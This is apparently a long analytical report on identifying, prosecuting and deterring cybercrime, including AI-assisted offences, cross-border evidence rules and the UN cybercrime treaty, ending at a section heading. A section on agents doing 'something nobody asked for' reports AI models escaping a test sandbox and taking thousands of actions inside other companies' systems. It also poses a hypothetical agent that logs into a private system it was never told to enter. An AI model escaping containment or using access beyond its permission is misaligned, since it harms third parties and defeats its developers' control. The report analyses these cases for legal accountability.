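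An account may also be traced to a person who does not exist. *A Review of Crime at Machine Speed* (Bailo, Sirignano and colleagues, 2026) describes synthetic identity fraud, in which offenders combine real and invented details into a new identity that can be used to open bank accounts and build up a credible history over years. A stolen account is worse for investigators because it leads to a real, innocent person. Offenders also specialise, and many attackers rent their malware from a service, so finding out who wrote the code does not reveal who used it, and the user may never have known the author's name.

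If investigators are 95% sure of each of the four links in the chain, and the doubts are independent, they can be only about 81% sure of the whole. That might justify searching the suspect's home, but almost one in five people convicted on such evidence would be innocent. The search may then turn up, for example, the victim's bank details on the suspect's computer, which can make up for a weak link earlier in the chain.

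### Accusing a group and convicting a person

Governments often attribute attacks without planning to go to court. Intelligence attribution can support sanctions or a public accusation without naming an individual, and it may rest on secret sources or on a company's judgement that an attack resembles earlier ones. TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026), from a company that sells software for tracing cryptocurrency, attributes 61% of the cryptocurrency stolen in the first half of 2026 to North Korea. That finding is useful to a finance ministry, but a prosecutor cannot put a country on trial for the thefts. In March 2026 a US executive order told agencies to use security companies' intelligence more for attribution and disruption, which should produce more findings of this kind.

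A court needs a named defendant, evidence that the defence can examine and challenge, and a precise account of what happened. In August 2026 the US Justice Department announced that Chinese hackers had claimed victims across the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA. *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department then changed the text to say that these bodies had been targets and that the hackers had breached only some of them. At a trial, such a correction could change a completed offence into an attempt.

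An indictment names a person and sets out evidence, but no court tests that evidence if the accused stays out of reach, as many indicted hackers do.

### Why attribution often succeeds

An offender has to stay anonymous at every step, often for years, and a single mistake may be enough for investigators to identify them. Even skilled offenders make mistakes. In April 2026 Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin each received four years in prison for attacks with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Both worked in cybersecurity and presumably knew how investigators trace attacks. The US Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme* (2026) reports that in September a court sentenced Cameron Wagenius, a 22-year-old former soldier, to 70 months for a conspiracy to hack and extort telecommunications companies.

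Payments are one of the best sources of evidence. Most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger that the offender cannot erase. Investigators group the addresses that seem to belong to one owner, then follow the money until it reaches an exchange that checks its customers' identities, which they can ask for a name. According to TRM Labs, some thieves move stolen funds between currencies and through services that require no identification, so investigators have to trace the money through many steps. Converting the proceeds into ordinary money is still the hardest step for the thief.

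In court, a cryptocurrency ledger proves only that money moved between addresses. Grouping addresses under one owner is an inference that the defence can challenge, and linking them to a person depends on an exchange's records. Some exchanges check identities poorly, and criminals can now buy AI-generated identity documents that pass the checks at others.

Specialisation also puts offenders at risk, because their associates can testify against them. When US prosecutors pursued the managers of Backpage, a website for prostitution advertisements, the chief executive and the marketing director pleaded guilty and gave evidence, and the court convicted three of their colleagues. Shared servers carry a similar risk, since a server may hold the messages and payment details of everyone who used it. Police dismantled the servers of the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024, and in May US prosecutors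 indicted the man they believe ran it. The servers may have helped to identify him, though the timing doesn't prove it.

Investigators do identify some offenders. American courts sentenced 2,590 people between 2014 and 2021 for federal offences that involved hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web, or about 320 a year. But the FBI received more than a million cybercrime complaints in 2025, and TechTarget notes that recent convictions have mostly been of affiliates and mid-level operators.

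### From first clue to arrest in eight months

On 4 November 2025, between 5:00 pm and 8:46 pm, someone cancelled 46,812 accounts on Bandai Channel, a Japanese streaming service for animation, at about 200 a minute. The company blocked the attacker's internet address, but he kept going by changing it about 30 times. He had found a flaw in the service by studying its data traffic, and had used ChatGPT to write the program that exploited it.

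The company reported the attack that same month. Tuoi Tre News' *Japanese boy arrested for booting users off streaming service* (2026) reports that police used communication records to identify a 15-year-old in Tokorozawa, near Tokyo. Changing addresses defeats a block but is less useful against an investigation, because each new address creates another record and investigators may need only one that leads to the offender's home.

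The police first arrested him in June 2026 for a smaller offence, logging in to the service with another user's account. According to Antoniuk, in *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service*, the investigation that followed linked him to the wider attack. The police arrested him for that attack in July, and he admitted it. He said he had no grudge against the company and enjoyed analysing network communications.

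The investigation took eight months even though conditions were very favourable. The victim reported the attack promptly, the records still existed, the suspect lived a short train ride from the detectives, and he confessed. If he had lived in a country that ignored Japanese requests for evidence, investigators might have completed the first step and failed at the others.

### Other cases involving chatbots

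Japanese police have arrested several other people who allegedly used a chatbot to commit computer crime.

| Case | Alleged offence | Arrest for it | Interval | Earlier arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryuki Hayashi | March 2023 | May 2024 | 14 months | SIM card fraud, March 2024 |
| Rakuten Mobile, three boys | May to August 2024 | by February 2025 | about 6 months from the last act | |
| Kaikatsu Club, first suspect | January 2025 | December 2025 | 11 months | Card fraud, November 2025 |
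| Kaikatsu Club, second suspect | January 2025 | July 2026 | 18 months | |
| Bandai Channel | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months | Use of another person's account, June 2026 |

Hayashi, a former factory worker with no expertise in malware, put together a ransomware-like virus by asking AI systems roundabout questions that hid his purpose. Police came across the virus on a computer from his home after arresting him for using fake identification to get a SIM card, according to The Japan News' *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024). He lacked a program he needed to make the virus work, so it probably never harmed anyone who could have reported it. In October 2024 he became the first person in Japan to be convicted of a crime involving generative AI and received a three-year sentence, suspended for four years, according to Dissent's *In legal first, Japan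 convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (2024).

The first Kaikatsu suspect was 17 when police accused him of taking about 7.25 million membership records from a chain of internet cafes. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) says he admitted it and told investigators that finding weaknesses in systems was fun. Digital Watch's *Japanese high-schooler suspected of hacking net-cafe chain using AI* reports that police had arrested him the month before over credit card fraud. The Tokyo Reporter's *Tokyo teen accused of using ChatGPT in cyberattack* (2026) covers the arrest of the second suspect, who was 16 at the time of the attack.

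In three of the four investigations, the police had already arrested a suspect for a simpler crime. People who experiment with one kind of crime often commit others, and a carelessly committed crime may lead police to one that was better hidden. This helps a force that seizes computers and searches them properly, but it helps much less when the attack is the only contact with the offender.

The Rakuten case shows that police can sometimes prove only a small part of what they suspect. Police believe that the boys, aged 14 to 16, used stolen passwords and a program that incorporated ChatGPT to obtain at least 2,500 mobile phone subscriptions, which they sold for cryptocurrency. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the arrests covered only 105 of these subscriptions, about 4%. The boys' computers held 3.3 billion sets of login details, so police had plenty of evidence, but each charge still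 has to match a particular subscription with a particular stolen password.

All these cases were solved, so we can't infer from them how often police fail. They do show that using a chatbot does not make a person hard to find.

### What AI changes for investigators

AI removes some of the clues investigators use to identify offenders. Janus (2026), in *Cybercrime in the age of artificial intelligence (AI)*, points out that odd wording and typing mistakes no longer give scams away. Those mistakes also helped investigators, because they could suggest a writer's first language or link messages from the same person. An attacker's skill was another clue. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, describes how AI has removed the advantage that once set state-sponsored hackers apart, so analysts can no longer treat a sophisticated attack as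 good evidence of a government's involvement.

The number of cases is rising as well. TRM Labs counted 201 cryptocurrency hacks in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier, and thinks AI helped drive the increase. In July 2026 researchers described JadePuffer, a ransomware attack in which an AI agent did all the technical work after gaining access. The victim had no reliable way to pay, so investigators may have no payment to trace.

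AI enables hacking by people who don't know how to hide. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a novice who breached 14 companies with the help of AI agents and left serious flaws in his own work. Offenders like him should be easier to catch, but there may be many more of them. Suppose there are 100 hackers and police can identify 10 of them. If AI triples the number of hackers and doubles the share police can identify, police would identify 60, but the number who stay hidden would rise from 90 to 240. Novices may also become harder to catch, since they can ask an AI model to help cover their tracks.

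AI providers also hold evidence that earlier offenders never created. A provider may have a user's email address, payment details, internet addresses and a dated record of every request. According to Otto, Anthropic reported tracing one operation that produced hacking tools to a group of Chinese undergraduates. Victims' logs would be unlikely to supply that level of detail. This is intelligence attribution, which providers mostly use to ban accounts. To use the records in court, police would have to obtain them through a legal process, which may require mutual legal assistance if the provider is abroad.

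Prompts could be especially good evidence of purpose. A program that encrypts files has innocent uses, but a month of questions about how to demand a ransom is hard to explain. Even Hayashi's roundabout questions might have helped a prosecutor, since they suggest he knew what he was hiding. But the records are no help if the offender uses an open-weight model on his own computer, and they can mislead investigators if he uses someone else's account. Janus says criminals already trade in compromised AI accounts for the anonymity.

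AI makes other digital evidence easier to forge. A language model can generate an entire chat history that imitates a person's abbreviations and habitual mistakes, or an email with plausible technical headers. Bailo and colleagues argue that examiners should therefore check whether a person's devices, files and server logs agree with each other. These checks add work even when the evidence is genuine, because a guilty defendant can more plausibly claim that someone forged it. Records held by a bank or an AI provider may become more valuable, since neither side can easily alter them.

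Investigators use AI too. TRM Labs says it can trace money across several cryptocurrencies in minutes, work that once took specialists days. It also claims that AI has helped investigators and criminals about equally, but TRM sells tracing services, so that claim deserves some caution. Even with faster tracing, investigators may wait months for an exchange to give them an account holder's name.

British police do not seem to have kept pace. CETaS's *AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025), a study by Lancaster University and the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, drew on four months of interviews with people in government, industry and policing. It found that criminal use of AI was at an early stage but accelerating. According to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*, the study concluded that the police lacked the tools to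 tackle such crime effectively. It called for an AI Crime Taskforce within the National Crime Agency to log how criminal groups use AI and speed up the police's own adoption of it. The agency promised to "closely examine" the recommendations, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency responds to AI crime warning*. Interviews cannot show how many more suspects better tools would identify, and the study is now more than a year and a half old. Still, its proposal to record criminal use of AI is sensible, because without such records nobody can tell whether offenders are getting harder to identify.

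### When the agent did something nobody asked for

Identifying an attacker may not be enough to convict him, because most serious crimes also require a guilty state of mind. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers, explains that American statutes usually require the defendant to have acted knowingly, meaning he was aware of the facts that made his conduct criminal. Deliberately avoiding learning those facts can count as knowledge. Some offences require only recklessness, the conscious disregard of a serious risk.

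Using an AI agent changes little about proving intent in cases of ordinary misuse. A man who tells an agent to defraud pensioners intends the fraud as much as if he had written the messages himself. Intent is harder to prove when the agent goes beyond its instructions. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent to collect a competitor's prices, and the agent finds a password and logs in to the competitor's private system. The competitor has suffered an intrusion, but the shopkeeper may know nothing about it.

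A similar but much larger incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, with some safeguards reduced, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The models broke out and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, where they carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days. Above the Law notes that Hugging Face contacted law enforcement. The company learned who was responsible only days later, when OpenAI identified its own models. Anthropic then reviewed its records and found that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations, two of which had not noticed. In these cases attribution depended mainly on the developers' willingness to check their own records and publish what they found.

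*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that prosecutors could have a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. One of its offences covers a person who "recklessly causes damage", and running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some internet connection might well be reckless. The paper cites the case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across a network without further direction from him. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991.

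This argument is weak on access, because the same offence applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization". Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the intrusion itself must be intentional. Morris released a program he had designed to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried, however inadequately, to contain its models, and the shopkeeper only wanted some prices. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

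American officials have set out different enforcement priorities. An executive order of June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritise hacking cases in which someone uses AI to break the law, though giving these cases priority does not change what prosecutors must prove. ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that in September the FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested to Congress that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes. It also quotes some legal experts who think that any criminal case over the autonomous attacks would face an extremely high burden.

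Prosecuting the provider instead of the user is usually even harder. To convict a company of aiding a crime, American prosecutors generally have to show that it wanted the crime to succeed. Backpage's staff rewrote illegal advertisements to help customers avoid detection. FedEx, by contrast, delivered drugs for illegal online pharmacies just as it delivered everything else. Prosecutors dropped their case four days into the trial, although they had alleged that officials repeatedly warned the company. The maker of a general-purpose AI model looks more like FedEx, while a company that designed and advertised a model for fraud would look more like Backpage.

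The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of a company that lets an AI system write to investors without checking each message. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* explains that if the system makes false statements, an offence that requires knowledge may have no offender, because no employee knew about them. The AI system cannot be guilty because it is not a legal person. According to Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood* (2025), the commission calls such cases "liability gaps" and mentions legal personality for AI as one possible, if radical, response. It's hard to see how legal personality would deter anyone unless the AI system owned something that a court could take away.

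Recklessness offences can narrow the gap, especially as warnings accumulate. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver but found no basis for a case against the company. But a California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. She had kept walking them without muzzles despite about 30 earlier incidents in which they were out of control or threatened someone. By the same reasoning, an AI company whose models have escaped from one test would find it harder to call a second escape unforeseeable. Victims can also sue for negligence, which requires no guilty mind. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expects repeated incidents to make harm easier to foresee in those cases too.

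These gaps mostly concern harm that no one intended. But they also let deliberate offenders claim, as a new defence, that the agent exceeded its instructions. The best way to test that claim is to read the instructions. If the user worked through a provider, police may be able to get them from the provider. If the user ran an open-weight model, police will depend on finding a copy on the user's own computer.

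## Offenders beyond the reach of the courts

Even when investigators have identified a suspect and can prove his intent, the authorities still have to bring him before a court. In 2018 Spanish police arrested the suspected leader of a gang that had attacked more than 100 financial institutions in over 40 countries. The investigation took several years and involved the FBI, Europol and police in Romania, Moldova, Belarus and Taiwan (Peters and Jordan, 2019, *Countering the Cyber Enforcement Gap*). Police could arrest him because he was in Spain. If he had been in Russia, the same evidence would probably have led to a public indictment but no arrest.

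The Home Office finds an international element in over two thirds of fraud cases. It says the most persistent threats have historically come from West Africa, Eastern Europe, India and China. Governments in these places differ greatly in how willing and able they are to help.

### Making law, gathering evidence and making arrests

A state can apply its criminal law to much conduct abroad. English courts can try a fraud if the loss occurs in England, so a man who defrauds a retired woman living there commits an English crime even if he never visits the country. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act can even cover a foreigner's attack on a computer outside the United States if the computer's use affects American commerce.

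A state's powers to investigate and arrest mostly stop at its border. The classic authority is the 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice in the *Lotus* case. The *Lotus*, a French steamer, had hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people. When it reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, and a Turkish court convicted him. The Permanent Court held that Turkey could apply its law to what he had done outside its territory, but that no state may exercise its power on another's territory without permission. Turkey could try the officer because he had sailed into a Turkish port, but someone who commits fraud online has no reason to travel to the victim's country.

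Police may not search a house abroad without the other state's consent, but a state can often order a company that does business on its territory to hand over data stored elsewhere. It has no comparable way to arrest a suspect abroad without that consent. A legislature can therefore easily create a new AI offence and apply it to foreigners, but doing so does not make them easier to arrest.

### A cross-border case, step by step

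Suppose police have traced the messages on the woman's phone to a rented server in another country. They first need to have the company's records frozen, which prevents their deletion but does not let anyone read them. Under the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime (the Budapest Convention), police can ask their foreign counterparts to have the data frozen for at least 60 days. The European Union's new preservation orders also last 60 days and can run to 90, according to Clifford Chance's *EU e-Evidence Regulation and Directive* (2026).

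To obtain data from a company abroad, the police have traditionally needed mutual legal assistance. A prosecutor drafts a request, and a central authority, usually in the justice ministry, sends it to its counterpart abroad. Officials there check it against their own law and pass it to a local prosecutor, who may need a court order to serve on the company. The answer comes back by the same route. ComplexDiscovery reports that the European Commission puts the average time at 10 months. That is much longer than the 60 days for which the Budapest Convention requires data to be frozen at a minimum, but the data must stay frozen while the other state considers a formal request, so the police only have to file the request before the freeze ends.

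The delays add up because the answer to one request often shows where to send the next. The server company's records might lead to an email provider in a third country, and the emails to a cryptocurrency exchange in a fourth. At the average speed, three requests in a row take 30 months, all before the police ask anyone to arrest the man. More than half of criminal investigations involve a cross-border request for electronic evidence, according to Eurojust's *Growing number of data requests and complex legal landscape among key challenges*. Europol's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* notes that the legal procedures were not designed for this kind of evidence, which can disappear quickly.

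Many states will help only if the conduct is also a crime under their own law, a condition called dual criminality. This used to be a serious obstacle. In 2000 investigators traced the ILOVEYOU worm, which infected millions of computers, to a former student in Manila, but the Philippines had no law against what he had done. Prosecutors there dropped the case, and he could not be extradited either. The problem has since eased. According to the Council of Europe, 134 states had cybercrime offences in line with the Budapest Convention by December 2025, up from 70 in 2013. It could return if countries create AI-specific offences that have no equivalent elsewhere, so a prosecutor seeking a suspect from abroad will usually do better to charge him with ordinary fraud.

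Extradition requires a separate request, with its own hearing and appeals, and often a final decision by a minister. It can be fairly quick. In October 2021, Polish authorities detained Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian who had carried out ransomware attacks, and they sent him to the United States five months later. It can also fail, even between close allies. In 2002, American prosecutors indicted Gary McKinnon, a British man who had broken into military and NASA computers, but the British home secretary blocked his extradition in 2012 because of the risk that he would kill himself.

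Many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens. Russia's constitution and Chinese law forbid such extraditions, and Germany allows them mainly to other EU members and international courts. The Budapest Convention requires a state that refuses on this ground to refer the case to its own prosecutors if the requesting state asks. A trial at home can be a good substitute for extradition, but a safe haven neither extradites offenders nor tries them.

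### Faster routes to the evidence

Governments have made more progress on obtaining evidence than on making arrests. Since 18 August 2026, a court or prosecutor in one EU country has been able to send an order for data directly to a provider's representative in another, as CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules* explains. The provider generally has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency, and Denmark is the only EU country outside the system. At ten days each, the three requests would take 30 days instead of 30 months. This comparison favours the new system, because ten days is a legal deadline and ten months is the average time requests actually took, but the gain should be large even if companies often miss the deadline.

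American law generally forbids US companies to give the content of people's messages to a foreign government. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lifts this ban for countries that sign a bilateral agreement with the United States, and those countries' authorities can then order data directly from the company. The British agreement took effect in October 2022 and the Australian one in January 2024. By October 2024, Britain had made more than 20,000 requests, nearly all for live interception, while the United States had made 63. The imbalance reflects where the companies are based. Many of the largest AI providers are also American, so police in other countries will often have to get a suspect's chatbot conversations from a foreign company.

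Progress on treaties has been slower. The Budapest Convention is well established, with 82 parties by May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). A Second Additional Protocol would let police in one country directly ask a company in another for subscriber information (details of who holds an account), and would provide for joint investigations and rapid help in emergencies. It opened for signature in May 2022 and needs five ratifications to take effect. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* lists 52 signatories but only four ratifications, the latest by Costa Rica in April 2026.

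### The UN convention and its critics

China, India and Russia have never joined the Budapest Convention. Russia regards the convention's duties to cooperate in cross-border investigations as a violation of sovereignty, according to The Cipher Brief's *The UN Cybercrime Convention Is Digital Solidarity's First Real Test*. Russia proposed a United Nations treaty instead, and the General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories, including Britain, Canada and Australia but not the United States. Only three states have ratified the new treaty. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, so it will probably not help investigators for years.

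Parties to the UN Convention against Cybercrime will have to create a common set of cybercrime offences, give their police powers to preserve and seize data, and assist each other with evidence and extradition. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo (2025), in *From Budapest to Hanoi*, think the convention could help most in the Global South, where many countries still lack such powers.

Critics worry about how authoritarian governments will use the UN cybercrime treaty. FDD's *The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), a memo from an American think tank, argues that the treaty makes democracies complicit in repression. The main concern is that states can use it to share electronic evidence of any serious crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government that punishes insults to its ruler with five years in prison could therefore ask another country for a critic's messages. Global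 Network Initiative's *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention* notes that governments already use cybercrime laws to expand surveillance and restrict speech.

Defenders reply that the treaty is much closer to the Budapest Convention than its origins suggest. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo compared the two and found largely parallel offences and powers, along with safeguards that go beyond those in earlier UN crime treaties. One safeguard, against discrimination, lets a state refuse a request for mutual legal assistance that it believes is meant to punish someone for their political opinions. According to Just Security, a coalition of democracies largely determined the final text and kept out the long list of speech offences that Russia, China and others wanted.

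This reply is fairly convincing for requests to a democracy, which can refuse them. It is weaker when one authoritarian state asks another for help, because each country applies the safeguards through its own legal system. But two such states could have helped each other without a treaty.

The convention's text may also change, as states will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating a supplementary protocol. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to criminalise the intentional spreading of false information with AI, and a Russian draft that covers extremism and the criminal use of AI and ends with a catch-all offence. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want proof of a gap in existing law before anyone adds offences. They have a good case on AI because, as Anjum and Abdalla point out, the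 convention is technologically neutral and so already covers fraud committed with a language model.

The UN cybercrime treaty probably won't bring offenders in safe havens within reach of the courts. All three states that have ratified it (Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam) opted out of the clause that sends disputes to the International Court of Justice, according to *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl. Vietnam will use the treaty as a basis for extradition only with parties that do the same. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that Russia's government plans to submit the treaty for ratification by the end of 2026, with reservations. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* argues that even if Russia opted out of the court's jurisdiction, it would still face periodic reviews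 of how it implements the treaty, but such reviews seem unlikely to deter ransomware gangs. The absence of the United States from the treaty matters more for ordinary cases, because most of the data that foreign governments ask for is held on American territory.

### Ransomware groups in Russia

Russia has the police and the technical skill to arrest ransomware gangs, as it showed in January 2022 when it detained 14 alleged members of one gang, REvil. Cooperation with the United States collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. Russian courts later convicted eight of the men, mainly over stolen payment cards. Four received sentences of up to six years in 2024, and the other four were released in 2025 because they had already served their sentences in detention.

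More often the state leaves such groups alone as long as they attack foreigners, and some ransomware is written to shut down when it finds a Russian-language computer. The boundary between the government and criminal groups is fluid, according to Just Security. In 2024, for example, Britain's National Crime Agency said that Maksim Yakubets's father-in-law, a former security service officer, had used his connections to protect the gang Evil Corp. American prosecutors had indicted Yakubets in 2019 as the gang's leader.

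Russian suspects are still at risk when they travel, and foreign police have caught several of them that way.

| Suspect | US accusation | Place and year of arrest | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Seleznev | Stealing and selling card numbers | Maldives, 2014 | Sentenced to 27 years; exchanged in August 2024 |
| Alexander Vinnik | Laundering criminals' cryptocurrency | Greece, 2017 | Pleaded guilty; exchanged in February 2025 |
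| Vladislav Klyushin | Hacking for insider trading | Switzerland, 2021 | Sentenced to nine years; exchanged in August 2024 |
| Vladimir Dunaev | Writing code for the Trickbot malware | South Korea, 2021 | Sentenced to five years and four months |
| Rostislav Panev | Developing the LockBit ransomware | Israel, 2024 | Extradited to the United States in March 2025 |
| Daniil Kasatkin | Negotiating ransoms | France, 2025 | Exchanged in January 2026, before extradition |

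Four of the six went home in prisoner exchanges, though these are well-known cases and not a representative sample. Seleznev still spent ten years in custody and Vinnik more than seven, but Kasatkin was back in Russia about seven months after his arrest. Exchanges also give Russia a reason to arrest foreigners it can trade, so a Western government that detains a hacker may put one of its own citizens at risk.

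### What an indictment does without an arrest

Most indicted Russian hackers stay in Russia, and American prosecutors know that when they file the charges. An indictment still means that the suspect can't safely travel to most of Europe. If the government also sanctions him, it freezes any assets within its reach and forbids its citizens to do business with him. Sanctions can be a particular problem for a ransomware gang, because its income depends on victims being willing to pay. After the United States sanctioned Evil Corp in December 2019, American companies that paid the gang risked breaking the law. The gang responded by renaming its ransomware several times, and at least one member later used LockBit's, apparently to hide who would receive the money.

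These penalties are much lighter than a prison sentence but easier to impose, since investigators only have to identify the offender. In the invented example from earlier, a penalty that required only that someone report the fraud and investigators identify the offender would follow 1.5% of frauds, about four times the share that end in a conviction. In practice, governments indict and sanction very few people, mostly leaders of big groups, so an ordinary fraudster has little reason to expect either.

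Prosecutors face a trade-off between naming a suspect and catching him. If they keep the indictment sealed, he may travel to a country that will arrest him. If they publish it, the government can expose and sanction him, but he will know to stay at home.

There is little evidence that such indictments deter anyone. In the best-known case, the United States indicted five Chinese military officers in May 2014 for stealing trade secrets, and the security company FireEye later found that break-ins by China-based groups had fallen sharply from the middle of that year. FireEye gave several possible reasons, including a reorganisation of the Chinese military, and the hackers may also have become better at hiding. A government that wants good relations with Washington can also order its officers to stop, but only the state that shelters a criminal gang can give it that order.

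Anecdotes suggest that charges do little to deter criminals whom the courts cannot reach. Evil Corp kept operating for years after the charges against Yakubets. Mikhail Matveev, indicted in 2023 for ransomware attacks on a police department and other targets, had his wanted poster printed on T-shirts. Russian prosecutors charged him in late 2024 with writing malicious software, for reasons they did not fully explain. An arrest at home might well worry his colleagues more than an American indictment does, but American prosecutors cannot arrange one.

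### Scam compounds in Southeast Asia

The man who defrauded the retired woman might not be working for himself. In parts of Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, criminal groups run guarded compounds where workers spend long days messaging strangers, often feigning romance before they suggest an investment. Recruiters lure many workers with offers of ordinary jobs, and guards take their passports and beat those who refuse to work. In 2023 the UN human rights office estimated that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be forced to work this way.

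Identifying an offender is less useful when the offender is doing forced labour. Investigators might trace a message to the person who typed it and find a trafficking victim. Convicting him would be unjust, and it would deter hardly anyone, because he did not choose to be there and the operation's owners can replace him. Punishment might deter the owners, but they never write the messages themselves, so tracing a message to its author does not identify them.

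The owners often have local protection. On Myanmar's border with Thailand, compounds operate on land controlled by an armed militia, whose leader the United States sanctioned in May 2025. The central government could not easily arrest him even if it wanted to. When the authorities do act, much of the business moves. In February 2025 Thailand cut electricity to the border area, and the militia released about 7,000 workers. That October Myanmar's army raided KK Park, one of the largest compounds, and more than 1,500 people fled across the river to Thailand. The Home Office says some operators relocate or switch countries to evade crackdowns, and that the model has spread to South America and Europe. One compound, on the Isle of Man, had dozens of workers.

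China has punished compound owners more severely than any other country. It pressured the authorities and militias in northern Myanmar, who have handed over tens of thousands of suspects since 2023. In September 2025 a Chinese court sentenced 11 members of the Ming family's crime group to death, and China executed them in January 2026. China could do this because it shares a long border with Myanmar and has great influence over the groups that control the other side. Few other victims' governments have comparable leverage, and many would not want to send suspects to a trial that could end in execution.

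The Prince Group case shows how much a government can do without having the suspect in custody. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, chairman of Prince Group, a large Cambodian conglomerate, with running forced-labour scam compounds. They alleged that two of the company's sites held 1,250 phones controlling 76,000 social media accounts. Chen had been an adviser to Cambodia's prime minister, and the company denied wrongdoing. Prosecutors also sought forfeiture of 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, which the US government already held. On the same day the United States and Britain imposed sanctions, and Britain froze Chen's London properties. In January 2026 Cambodia arrested him and sent him to China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States.

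The United States held the money, while China had custody of Chen. The money may matter more to the victims, but a court has to decide who owns it, and many of them will struggle to prove which bitcoin came from their savings. The case also suggests that a government that shelters an offender may eventually stop. Cambodia had tolerated Chen for years but gave him up within three months of the indictment and sanctions. Chinese pressure may have mattered more than the American charges, but the publicity made him much harder to protect. His office buildings in London probably also made him easier to pressure, since foreign governments can freeze much less from a fraudster who owns a laptop and a few thousand dollars in cryptocurrency.

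### Arrests by the local police

It is usually simpler for offenders' own police to arrest them. INTERPOL cannot arrest anybody, but it can pass on intelligence and bring national forces together for joint operations. Each force acts on its own territory, so no extradition is needed. Operation Serengeti 2.0, from June to August 2025, involved 18 African countries and Britain. INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025) reports 1,209 arrests and $97.4 million recovered, in cases with nearly 88,000 victims. The first Serengeti a year earlier had led to 1,006 arrests, according to INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024). Anjum and Abdalla link to a 2026 operation that led to 1,462 arrests and recovered more than $105 million.

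English courts sentence about 3,600 people a year for fraud. Three months of coordinated operations in Africa, a region from which offenders have long defrauded British victims, produced a third as many arrests. Enforcement can therefore work despite distance and borders.

One investment scheme in Zambia accounted for about 65,000 of the 88,000 victims in Serengeti 2.0. They had lost around $300 million, more than three times what the whole operation recovered. The arrests also included 60 people who were running illegal cryptocurrency mines in Angola, which has little to do with defrauding individuals. Recoveries vary a lot between operations. They came to about $80,000 per arrest in Serengeti 2.0, but only about $5,000 in Operation Sentinel that autumn, when police in 19 countries arrested 574 people and recovered about $3 million, according to INTERPOL's *574 arrests and USD 3 million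 recovered in coordinated cybercrime operation* (2025). INTERPOL's announcements count arrests rather than convictions, and those counts don't measure whether the arrests reduced crime.

Foreign money can put more offenders within reach of a court in countries where the police are willing but lack training and equipment, though not in Russia. Peters and Jordan argue that donor governments have neglected this sort of help, and that agreements to cooperate do little for a police force that cannot analyse a seized phone. They also warn that some governments that made cybercrime a priority have regularly used the effort against journalists and opposition figures. A donor has much less say over whom a police force investigates than over whether to train it.

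## What happens to crime after arrests and takedowns

To find out whether arrests and takedowns reduce crime, researchers need to measure it before and after the police act. There is no good measure of fraud, because victims report so little of it. Some online crimes are easier to count. Researchers run decoy machines that receive attack traffic, ransomware gangs publish the names of their victims, and cryptocurrency ransoms appear on a public ledger. The best evidence therefore comes from a few criminal markets, and little of it deals directly with AI.

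Researchers usually measure the effect of police action with an interrupted time series. They fit a model to weekly counts of attacks, accounting for the long-run trend and seasonal changes, and estimate how far the counts departed from that pattern after the police acted. The estimate is wrong if something else that affects attacks changed in the same weeks. A comparison country helps, because a new hacking tool would probably affect both countries, while a national police campaign should affect only one. Researchers also study traffic to seized websites to see where customers go, and forum posts to see whether they have become more afraid, though people who post on hacking forums may not be honest or typical of offenders.

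### Websites that sell denial-of-service attacks

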